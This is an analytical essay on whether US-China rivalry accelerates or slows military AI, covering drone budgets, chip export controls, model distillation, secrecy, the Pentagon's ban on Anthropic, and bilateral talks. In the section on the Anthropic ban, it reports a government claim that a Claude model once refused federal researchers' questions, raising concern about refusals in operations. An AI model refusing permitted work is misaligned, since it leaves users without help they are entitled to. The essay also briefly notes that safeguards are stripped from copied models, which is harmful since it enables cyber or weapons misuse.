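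Approved money takes time to reach factories. Congress passed about $150 billion in extra defence spending by reconciliation in 2025, and the Department of Defense assigned $4.9 billion of it to low-cost weapons, according to its *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview*. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that almost a year after the law passed, the government had committed only half of the reconciliation money to contracts and other obligations. The committee wants Congress to fund such work through regular annual budgets, which it thinks would give companies more reason to invest in their own research and factories. If it is right, a smaller but steadier budget could produce more drones than a single large payment.

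### From Replicator to a new command

The Pentagon had already tried to counter Chinese forces by quickly fielding thousands of cheap, expendable drones under the Replicator initiative, announced in 2023. By 2025, the programme was "limping along", according to Defense One (2026). It had no permanent home or consistent funding, and members of Congress criticised its stalled progress. The Pentagon dissolved it late that year and gave its work to DAWG.

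Published accounts of Replicator's end do not include a full count of the drones it delivered, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The programme still counts against the view that rivalry speeds up fielding. Its stated purpose was to compete with China, and the Pentagon's leaders supported it, yet the fiscal year 2025 request for it was only $500 million and it did not gain a lasting place in the bureaucracy.

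To address the organisational problem, Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with some of the equipment-buying powers that normally belong to the services. A team called Project Agincourt, which Vincent (2026) discusses in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, is to set up the command within a year.

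The memo that Vincent obtained sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing the command's first permanent commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. It also includes a plan to direct the services to create career fields in robotics. If Rosen is right that peacetime innovation depends on promotions, these career fields may matter more than the headquarters. But the process he describes takes far longer than the one year Project Agincourt has. The United States has also been fighting Iran, so this is not quite a test of peacetime innovation.

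Congress must pass a law to create a command of this kind, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts that it will. If it does not, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. That might be enough to open an office, but the Air Force and Navy will keep their largest drone programmes in any case. Cancian expects friction because the services have different needs and a single headquarters may manage them badly.

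### What American forces have received

By early December 2026, American forces had received far fewer systems than the budget figures suggest. The table shows the furthest stage each of several programmes had publicly reached.

| System | Furthest stage |
|---|---|
| LUCAS, a cheap attack drone similar to Iran's Shahed-136 | In use; first combat in the war with Iran |
| Launched Effects, small Army drones that fly ahead of the troops | Nearly 1,500 delivered |
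| Small attack drones for combat units | Orders under a plan to buy about 340,000 in two years |
| Drones that fly beside crewed fighters | Production contracts with two companies |
| Software for one operator to direct a mixed fleet | Prize competition worth up to $100 million |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | Request for $46 billion |

The Army's delivery of Launched Effects, a type of small drone, is the best documented. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that the Army began fielding them in early 2026, had reached 11 divisions by late November, and was due to reach the twelfth and last in December. The Army was on schedule to meet a deadline set by Pentagon leaders, so it can field small drones quickly when it has the money and a fixed date.

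The plan for 340,000 attack drones has a budget of $1 billion, or about $2,900 each. At that price, most will probably have simple electronics and limited autonomy. In September the start-up Vector won an order for 5,000 of them by finishing fourth in the long-range category of a competition.

The programmes closest to the troops generally need the least new AI. The software for directing mixed fleets is more ambitious. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes how it is supposed to turn a commander's spoken or written instructions into orders for different kinds of vehicle, including ones not designed to work together. Companies compete in increasingly hard rounds and drop out if they fail one. The software's goals resemble the battle-management goals of Strategic Computing in the 1980s, but the companies can now build on commercial language models, which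 DARPA did not have. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over terms of use has shown that access to such models is not guaranteed.

### What outsiders know about China

A 2017 Chinese government plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon. In 2024 Xi Jinping called technology the "main battleground" of competition between great powers. These statements show that AI is a long-standing priority, but they include no budgets or delivery dates for weapons.

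Estimates of total Chinese military spending vary too widely to be much help. The Bulwark's *China's Getting Ready to Throw Its Weight Around* gives three figures for 2022: the official $230 billion, about $450 billion implied by a Pentagon report, and $711 billion calculated by an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, who allowed for lower Chinese wages and prices. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Chinese spending in 2025 at $336 billion. In December 2026 President Trump, arguing for his own budget, claimed that China was spending more than $4 trillion including subsidies, about twelve times the Stockholm institute's figure.

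The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). The group estimates that China moved ahead in 2022, by about $3 billion. The United States still has a much larger defence budget but spends more of it on maintaining existing forces.

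The study estimates what the United States would have to pay for systems comparable to China's, not what Beijing actually paid, according to Hindustan Times' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year*. This makes sense for comparing the equipment two countries acquire, but China's $6 billion lead is only 4 percent, and a small error in the assumed price of a Chinese ship or missile could erase it. Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute warned in 2022 that exaggeration of threats was a major problem in work on Chinese capabilities. His warning, made four years before the study appeared, is a reason for caution about the whole field rather than a finding about this estimate.

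Ships, aircraft and missiles presumably account for most of the $158 billion. The best-known figure for AI itself comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which concluded from public records of purchases in 2020 that the Chinese military probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. Those records would have left out secret contracts. The figure is not directly comparable with the estimate of $5 billion for American military AI in the same year, because the American figure covers research and the Chinese one covers purchases.

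Civilian investment in AI is larger than military investment. Chinese government funds invested about $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a Stanford University estimate, an average of nearly $8 billion a year. Some of the companies' work will have military uses, though nobody outside China can say how much.

There is even less evidence about what China has fielded. Two US officials told Frenkel and colleagues that China is developing ways for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input, but they were describing research, not equipment in service. China has published no equivalent of the US Army's count of 1,500 drones in 11 divisions. The published figures therefore cannot show whether a Chinese programme is well ahead of its American equivalent or well behind it.

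### The Beijing parade and Anduril's drone

The sequence from China's September 2025 parade to Anduril's early start on a similar drone is the clearest recent example of apparent action and reaction in military AI, so how strongly each step is connected to the next deserves examination.

The claim that the Pentagon concluded it was lagging is the best supported, because three US defence and intelligence officials described that conclusion to Frenkel and colleagues. The link to Anduril's schedule is based on one unnamed defence official's account. Frenkel and colleagues also report that officials pushed American companies to "step up", but they give no order, payment or date.

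Most of the work came before the parade. The US Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to develop these drones in April 2024, and Anduril announced its Ohio factory in January 2025. Production began about 23 months after the Air Force made its choice, instead of the expected 26. If the parade accounts for the whole difference, it shortened this part of the programme by about 12 percent.

Dated documents could show whether China's parade sped up production at Anduril's factory. If the Air Force had paid Anduril in October 2025 to add a second shift and had cited the Chinese drones as the reason, there would be a strong case that the United States was reacting to China. If Anduril's plans from August 2025 already showed the factory running ahead of schedule, the parade would have had little to do with the faster production.

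General Atomics is a useful comparison because it is making a drone for the same Air Force programme and faces the same Chinese competition. If officials had responded to the parade by pressing for speed, General Atomics' schedule should have moved up too. If only Anduril's did, the cause is more likely something particular to Anduril, such as good management, an easier design, or a desire for larger orders. It would also help to know whether Anduril started making unrelated products early.

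Another problem is that American officials may already have known about the Chinese drones, since intelligence agencies watch Chinese factories and test sites. The parade might instead have alarmed the public, as Sputnik did in 1957, and helped officials who already wanted drones. Rivalry would still have mattered in that case, but through politics rather than new information.

The chain of responses may also have begun earlier, since the American programme was public for more than a year before the parade and Chinese designers could have been responding to it. Each government can then describe its own drones as a response to the other's, and a study that starts with the parade will make China appear to have moved first.

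Starting production early also doesn't guarantee early fielding. The Air Force still has to test the drones, train people to use them and work out how they should fight alongside crewed jets. If any of these takes longer than building the drones, starting production three months early won't bring fielding forward.

### Scharre's case against calling it an arms race

Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that competition over military AI was real but involved too little money to count as an arms race. Wallace's definition also requires two or more states to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of competition between them, not domestic politics. Scharre later estimated that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget, compared with 0.7 percent in 2020.

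The 2027 request could raise that share considerably, depending on what one counts as AI.

| What counts as AI | Amount requested | Share of a $1.5 trillion budget |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative autonomy only | $4.5 billion | 0.3 percent |
| Everything requested for DAWG | $54.6 billion | 3.6 percent |
| DAWG and government-owned AI infrastructure | $100.6 billion | 6.7 percent |

These figures exclude AI research in other parts of the budget, so even the last row may be too low. But DAWG's request includes a great deal of equipment that needs no AI. Full funding would probably raise the share well above 1 percent but leave it a small part of the total.

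Wallace's test applies to military spending as a whole, and the US result depends on the reconciliation package. The full request is 42 percent larger than the 2026 budget, far above the 10 percent that Wallace treated as a sign of an arms race. The regular budget alone, about $1.15 trillion, would be about 9 percent larger before adjusting for inflation, which is above the 4 to 5 percent he considered ordinary but below his threshold. China's official budget grew by 7.2 percent in 2025, also between those two levels. Given the funding that looked likely in early December 2026, Scharre's conclusion still holds by his own definition.

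But his definition can miss a technology race. Eisenhower responded to Sputnik by moving money into missiles while total defence spending hardly changed, and few people would deny that the United States was racing. A country could double its spending on military AI every year for several years without pushing its whole defence budget past Wallace's threshold. Scharre's figures are good evidence that AI was not driving defence budgets in 2021, but much weaker evidence about whether rivalry was speeding up AI work within those budgets.

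The requirement that competition be the cause is even harder to meet. Researchers would have to separate the effects of a rival from those of domestic politics, and the 2027 request has several plausible causes.

### Other reasons for the increase

American officials often explain the drone request by pointing to wars. When DefenseScoop (2026) asked about it, a Pentagon official talked about Ukraine's ability to fight drones with other drones cheaply and in large numbers. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Task & Purpose that Iran had used $100,000 drones to destroy radars worth millions. After seeing this, an American commander might well have wanted more money for drone defences even without knowing about China's drone programme.

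The breakdown of the request is consistent with both explanations, and neither clearly dominates. The $14.4 billion for stopping enemy drones looks mostly like a response to the lessons of recent wars. The $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack fits a war in the western Pacific better, because American supplies would have to cross thousands of kilometres of ocean within range of Chinese missiles. The $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems could fit either explanation.

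The war with Iran has also drawn money away from AI. By late October 2026, the Pentagon put the war's cost at more than $47 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Marjorie Taylor Greene Pushes Back on Trump's $1.5 Trillion Military Budget* (2026). MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the smaller package the House supported was largely for replacing munitions and paying for active conflicts. War helped make the case for drones, but it also created costs that Congress wanted to cover first.

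The Trump administration's late-2025 National Security Strategy emphasized the Chinese threat less than the Western Hemisphere and domestic issues, according to McBride in *China's military buildup makes US vulnerable, says Pentagon report*. The request for a 240-fold increase came a few months later. The US command responsible for Latin America is setting up its own autonomous warfare unit, partly to fight drug traffickers. Yet the Pentagon report that McBride describes warned of a "historic military buildup" by China, and the Senate committee named China first in its list of threats. Different parts of the government evidently want the same equipment for different reasons.

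Cheaper technology would have encouraged more buying in any case. LUCAS costs somewhere between $20,000 and $50,000, and the small drones in the 340,000-drone plan cost far less. Even an army with a fixed budget and no particular enemy in mind will probably buy more of a useful weapon when its price falls this much. The effect of lower prices is hard to separate from that of the wars, because Ukraine and Iran helped to show how well cheap drones work.

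Suppliers also have a clear interest in the increase. Anduril and its competitors gain from reports that China is ahead, just as Convair gained from reports of Soviet missiles in the 1950s. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told Frenkel and colleagues in February 2026 that the United States, China and Russia were all building AI weapons as a deterrent, an argument that can always be used to justify buying more. The Pentagon also wants to keep factories active without building too many drones, so it plans to spend heavily on DAWG in the early years and then cut back. None of this shows that lobbying caused the request. A fair test would compare drones with weapons that have less to do with China but whose makers lobby just as hard. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

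Congress's response makes it hard to explain the increase by a single cause. Fifteen months after the Beijing parade, a dispute over budget procedure was still holding up the drone money, even though the Pentagon, the president and the drone makers all wanted it. By comparison, the Eisenhower administration reversed its missile cuts and enlarged its plans within two months of Sputnik.

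## How rivalry slows military AI: controls, secrecy, disputes and restraint

The budget dispute that held up the American drone money could have happened without rivalry with China. Other delays are more closely tied to that rivalry. The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China, both governments guard their research, the Pentagon has banned the products of a leading American AI company, and some people in both countries want limits on AI. Each of these could slow military AI, though for different countries and at different stages.

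### How the chip controls work

Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, the best of which are designed by the American company Nvidia. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. A year later it extended the rules to chips that Nvidia had weakened to meet the original limits.

These rules left a large gap because Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese firms from data centres in the region, is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself, according to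 Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to close the gap with a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another listed country. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers of advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, as do many in the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

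The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 750 of these chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A company might stay below it by renting from several unconnected centres, but it would then struggle to train one large model across them.

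At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s could carry out about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly ten times as many to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A Chinese company limited to this much rented computing power could not train a frontier model with it, but could easily train software to recognise vehicles in drone video.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule partly on military grounds, arguing that models built with large amounts of computing power can help develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, or support cyber-espionage. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. So the controls target large general models with possible military uses and barely affect most of the software in drones.

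The limits on remote access may also be hard to enforce. The bureau used to advise that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had backed a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access. It now claims its rules have prohibited the practice since 2023. The announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The Commerce Department was also under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

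### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Some evidence suggests that the controls slow Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company had never lacked money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. In late November 2026, Reuters reported that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, had postponed releases because it had less access to such chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites this report and one from Bloomberg that data centres in Asia now have spare computing power. If Chinese customers have left those data centres and cannot replace what they rented, they have lost computing power.

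Neither report gives the length of the delay, and the new rule had been in force for only about a week. The total loss is hard to estimate because trade figures do not show how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad or obtain from smugglers.

Critics reply that the controls push China to make its own chips and to use fewer of them. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, weakened chips designed for China. It is now moving to Huawei's Ascend chips and rewriting its software for Huawei's programming tools. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence think that Chinese companies have chosen a leaner approach and may give up some performance (summarised in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026).

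Efficient methods make up for some of the missing chips, but they do not necessarily help China catch up. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American companies can apply them to far more chips. Chinese engineers also have to spend time rewriting software for Huawei's tools, while their American competitors can use that time to improve their models. Switching to domestic chips makes more sense over ten years than over two, because a Chinese chip industry that could match Nvidia would make the controls useless.

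The Pentagon's Emil Michael used this longer view to defend selling some American chips to China. According to The Cipher Brief, he testified in May that the White House had decided to offer chips "two versions behind" the best so that Chinese developers would keep using American programming tools and have less reason to build up their own industry. Elissa Slotkin, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, objected that these chips were still better than what China had.

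Chinese companies seem to be turning down the chips they could buy under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that there had been few orders because China was trying to develop its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind in making them. If he is right, it is odd that companies short of chips are not buying more H200s. Beijing may be discouraging purchases to make China self-sufficient, in which case some of the delay comes from China's own response to the rivalry.

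Chip controls probably hurt the Chinese military less than they hurt Chinese companies. The military can get scarce chips first, and much of what it wants from AI requires few chips. The controls are most likely to delay the invention of large models for planning, intelligence and cyber operations.

### How far behind China is

In 2026, estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones ranged from about three months to a year, while some analysts compared test scores instead. The estimates below come from The Cipher Brief, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and Tom's Hardware.

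| When in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| May | Emil Michael, Pentagon | 6 to 12 months |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6 percent in performance |
| August | American experts | Perhaps 6 months or less |
| September | Mozilla | 3 to 6 months, for models that anyone can download |
| October | China Daily, a state newspaper | About 3 percent in performance |
| Autumn | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months, between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
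| November | Tom's Hardware | Up to 9 months |

A small difference in scores can reflect a large difference in ability. If the leader gets 97 percent of a test right and the follower gets 94, the follower makes twice as many mistakes. How far behind the follower is in time also depends on how fast the leader is improving. A gap of 12 points means a lag of six months if the leader gains two points a month, and a year if it gains one.

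The choice of tests matters at least as much. Seven weeks after China Daily reported a gap of 3 percent, Tom's Hardware published scores from an index that combines many tests. The best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best public Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28 percent lower. Artificial Analysis, which produces the index, had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

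Estimates of the gap also depend on release dates. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released better models, so an analyst would have measured a much smaller gap in July than in September.

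None of these figures measures the effect of chip controls. China might have been behind even with all the chips it wanted, because American companies started earlier and have more money. It might also have taken the lead without the controls, in which case they have set it back by more than its present lag. A delay of several months seems plausible, but nobody can calculate it from the lag alone.

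A country's lag in military AI also depends on how quickly its armed forces adopt commercial models. A Pentagon official claimed in August that the department had recently brought a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release. If China's armed forces got a new model six months late, that lag would be nearly all of their delay if they approved the model within days, but only a third of it if approval took a year.

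### Model copying

Chinese developers may have kept the gap small partly by copying stronger models through distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

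American companies have responded by making their models harder to copy. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and companies now often hide their models' reasoning steps. DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with these changes. The nine-month estimate in Tom's Hardware assumes that such defences, together with the chip controls, will hold Chinese developers back further.

The companies would probably protect their models even if China were friendly, since any competitor could copy them. National rivalry adds government pressure and a military argument for doing so. Michael told the Senate that Chinese developers remove the safeguards from copied models, which could then help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. Successful defences would therefore slow the spread of these abilities as well as China's research, but it is too early to say by how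 much.

### Secrecy and foreign researchers

Secrecy can slow both sides, and the best measurements of its effect come from older technologies. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the First World War and the boycott of German scientists that followed, which cut off the two camps' researchers from each other's journals and conferences until the mid-1920s. Scientists who had relied on the best foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals, and fewer of their new ideas later appeared in patents.

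The economist Daniel Gross found a similar drawback within one country. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), Gross concludes that the orders kept the technology secret, but that other inventors built on it less and later. Classified AI research probably has the same problem, because a team that finds a better way to train a targeting system cannot tell most of the people who might improve it.

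In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of many scientists with Chinese connections. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion and colleagues, 2023) found that after the initiative began, Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans turned to other co-authors and published lower-quality work. The decline was largest among the most productive researchers. The study covers science in general, so the effect on AI could be larger or smaller.

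Limits on foreign researchers might hurt the United States more than China. MacroPolo, an American research group, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. In 2026 the Trump administration cut off foreigners' access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Some of the people shut out had helped invent the model, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. The government soon lifted the ban, and there is no estimate of how much work it delayed.

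Defenders of secrecy answer that openness helps whoever is behind. An American laboratory that publishes a new method may speed up AI worldwide but shorten its own country's lead. This is a reasonable argument for a government that cares mainly about staying ahead, but anyone who makes it concedes that secrecy slows invention overall. It is unclear how much of that slowing comes from great-power rivalry, since AI companies already keep secrets from one another for commercial reasons.

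### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

Chip controls and secrecy mostly affect invention, but a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic affected fielding. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Talks broke down in the winter, and in March 2026 Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

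| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth bars Anthropic's products from military contracts under two separate laws |
| Mid-July | The Air Force tells contractors to remove them from weapons and control software by 1 September |
| By mid-August | The Air Force tells the contractors to disregard the order for now |
| 27 August | A federal court in California strikes down the ban under one of the laws |
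| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the ban under the other law, by two votes to one |
| 18 November | The government asks the full appeals court not to rehear the case |

The ban threatened much existing work. Slotkin said in May that all the military services were using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon relied on them in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. Contractors had to find where their software used Claude, prepare to replace it within about six weeks, and then stop. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that those who depend on Anthropic still face legal risk and disruption.

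Yet there is no public record of a weapon that arrived late because of the ban. Michael said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management, directing interceptors and developing weapons. The Pentagon needed another supplier for those uses with or without the ban. The ban removed only the uses that Anthropic allowed, and other companies could take over at least some of them. Michael said that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all accepted the Pentagon's terms.

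The government also made an exception where Anthropic's technology was hardest to replace. The White House overruled the Pentagon and let the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, keep its contract with Anthropic. Senior NSA officials had argued that finding and repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be much harder without Anthropic's Mythos model. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A former official said that giving up the model would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

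Michael told CNBC that by November the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". The change probably disrupted work for some months at the offices and contractors that had to switch software, and may have led to poorer results where the replacement was worse. Officials and contractors have not published figures for either effect.

### Whether rivalry caused the dispute

China was one reason the Pentagon was in a hurry, and some of the uses it wanted were meant for a war between great powers. For example, Michael's plans for directing interceptors included shooting down Chinese missiles. A defense ministry with no strong enemy might have accepted Anthropic's limits or waited for a better offer, so in this sense the rivalry made a compromise less likely.

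But the known causes of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon were more immediate than great-power rivalry. Michael said that the Pentagon lost trust in Anthropic when the company asked about the use of its software in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. One of the two uses that Anthropic refused was surveillance of Americans. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia dealt with the Pentagon during the same rivalry without a comparable break, so rivalry alone cannot explain Anthropic's.

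The two courts disagreed about the government's motive, though both described a domestic one. The California judge found that the ban was "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The appeals court's majority found that the ban followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public statements on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

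The government's military reason for the ban was that a refusal by Claude during an operation could cost lives. It had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at a federal agency. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought this fear reasonable even though Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required proof of bad intent. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, so the legal position may change again.

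Rivalry therefore seems to have done more to make the dispute harmful than to cause it, because losing access to a leading model matters more to a country that fears falling behind. Fear of rivals also helped limit the damage, because officials who worried about foreign hackers fought to keep Mythos at the NSA.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's published passages on the agreement. The two are almost identical, except that the American one uses the name "super intelligence". Both refer to the "risks and benefits" of AI, and neither mentions weapons or armed forces.

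Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This might delay a release by the length of a test, but it could equally save time if one country learned from the other how to test well.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the American account covered military AI. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

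Even Bessent's version would probably not slow military AI development much. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally said that no major operation should start without a human being involved. An attack ordered by a general would meet that last condition even if the drones chose their own targets. Nearly every system the United States is now buying would meet it too. The agreement resembles one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has announced giving up a programme because of that promise.

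China may want more than this. Some Chinese officials have privately raised the idea of arms control for AI, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, thinks they see a capability gap favouring the United States. If so, the proposal has the same weakness as the MIRV talks of 1970, because it would require the leading country to give up an advantage. A limit on software would also be much harder to verify than the ABM Treaty was.

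The Commerce Department issued its new rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unsettled afterwards, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Calls to slow down

By August 2026, more than 1,300 AI workers had called on the United States to slow AI development. The idea is known as pacing, after the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Pacing concerns frontier models in general. It would affect the armed forces later, through the models they adapt, and would have little effect on cheap drones or the software that recognises their targets.

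Opponents of a slowdown, including some in the Trump administration, ask what China would do in the meantime. Amodei accepts part of their argument. In a passage that opens Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. If the lead were six months and Chinese developers kept their present pace, American companies could stop work for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before China drew level.

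If Chinese developers depend on copying, they would slow down when American companies did, because they would have fewer new abilities to copy. The American lead would then last longer, so officials who stress how much China copies have less reason to fear a pause than they may think. But better defences against copying would weaken this link, because they would force Chinese developers to do more of their own research.

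Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough for the United States to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large it had to be, nobody gave a clear answer, and existing policies imply that a larger lead is always better. Qian argues that the answer depends less on test results than on how threatening China seems, and that many claims about Chinese advantages mistake ambitions for achievements. If Qian is right, the chip controls could widen the lead for years without producing a pause.

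President Trump has so far refused to slow down. After agreeing to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he told other heads of government that AI had some "bad elements", but that the United States opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). For now, rivalry works against restraint by giving opponents of a pause an argument they would not otherwise have, though a president who dislikes regulation might refuse to slow down anyway.

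His administration has introduced one possible source of delay. In August it told the largest AI companies that the government would review their new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons, or to break into classified systems and the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review protects military systems from AI but does not limit the AI that armed forces may use. It also exempts models whose code users can customise, including many of China's.

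## Where the nuclear and missile comparisons fail for AI

Eisenhower slowed missile development by cutting its budget. The US government can review a new AI model before its release, but it cannot slow AI development the same way because private companies pay for most of the work on frontier models. AI also differs from nuclear weapons and missiles in what rivals can see, how fast they can copy it, and how much work remains after the invention. Some of these differences weaken the effect of rivalry, and others shift that effect from invention to fielding.

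### Companies pay for most of the work

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to calculations from company guidance in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Military AI budgets are much smaller, even counting everything the Pentagon has requested for drones and data centres.

| Spending | Billions of dollars |
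|---|---|
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 (planned) | 720 to 740 |
| The same companies, July to September 2026 | More than 210 |
| Pentagon request for its drone office (DAWG) and AI infrastructure, 2027 | 100.6 |
| Money DAWG received for 2026 | 0.2 |
| Chinese military purchases of AI-related systems, 2020 (estimate) | More than 1.6 |

In three months the four companies spent about twice what the Pentagon has requested for a year, but the two figures do not measure the same thing. The companies' total includes Amazon's warehouses and leaves out AI researchers' salaries. Their data centres also run online shops, email and advertising. The Pentagon's figure is only a request, and much of it is for equipment that needs little AI. The figures also overlap somewhat, because the Pentagon rents computing from several of the same companies.

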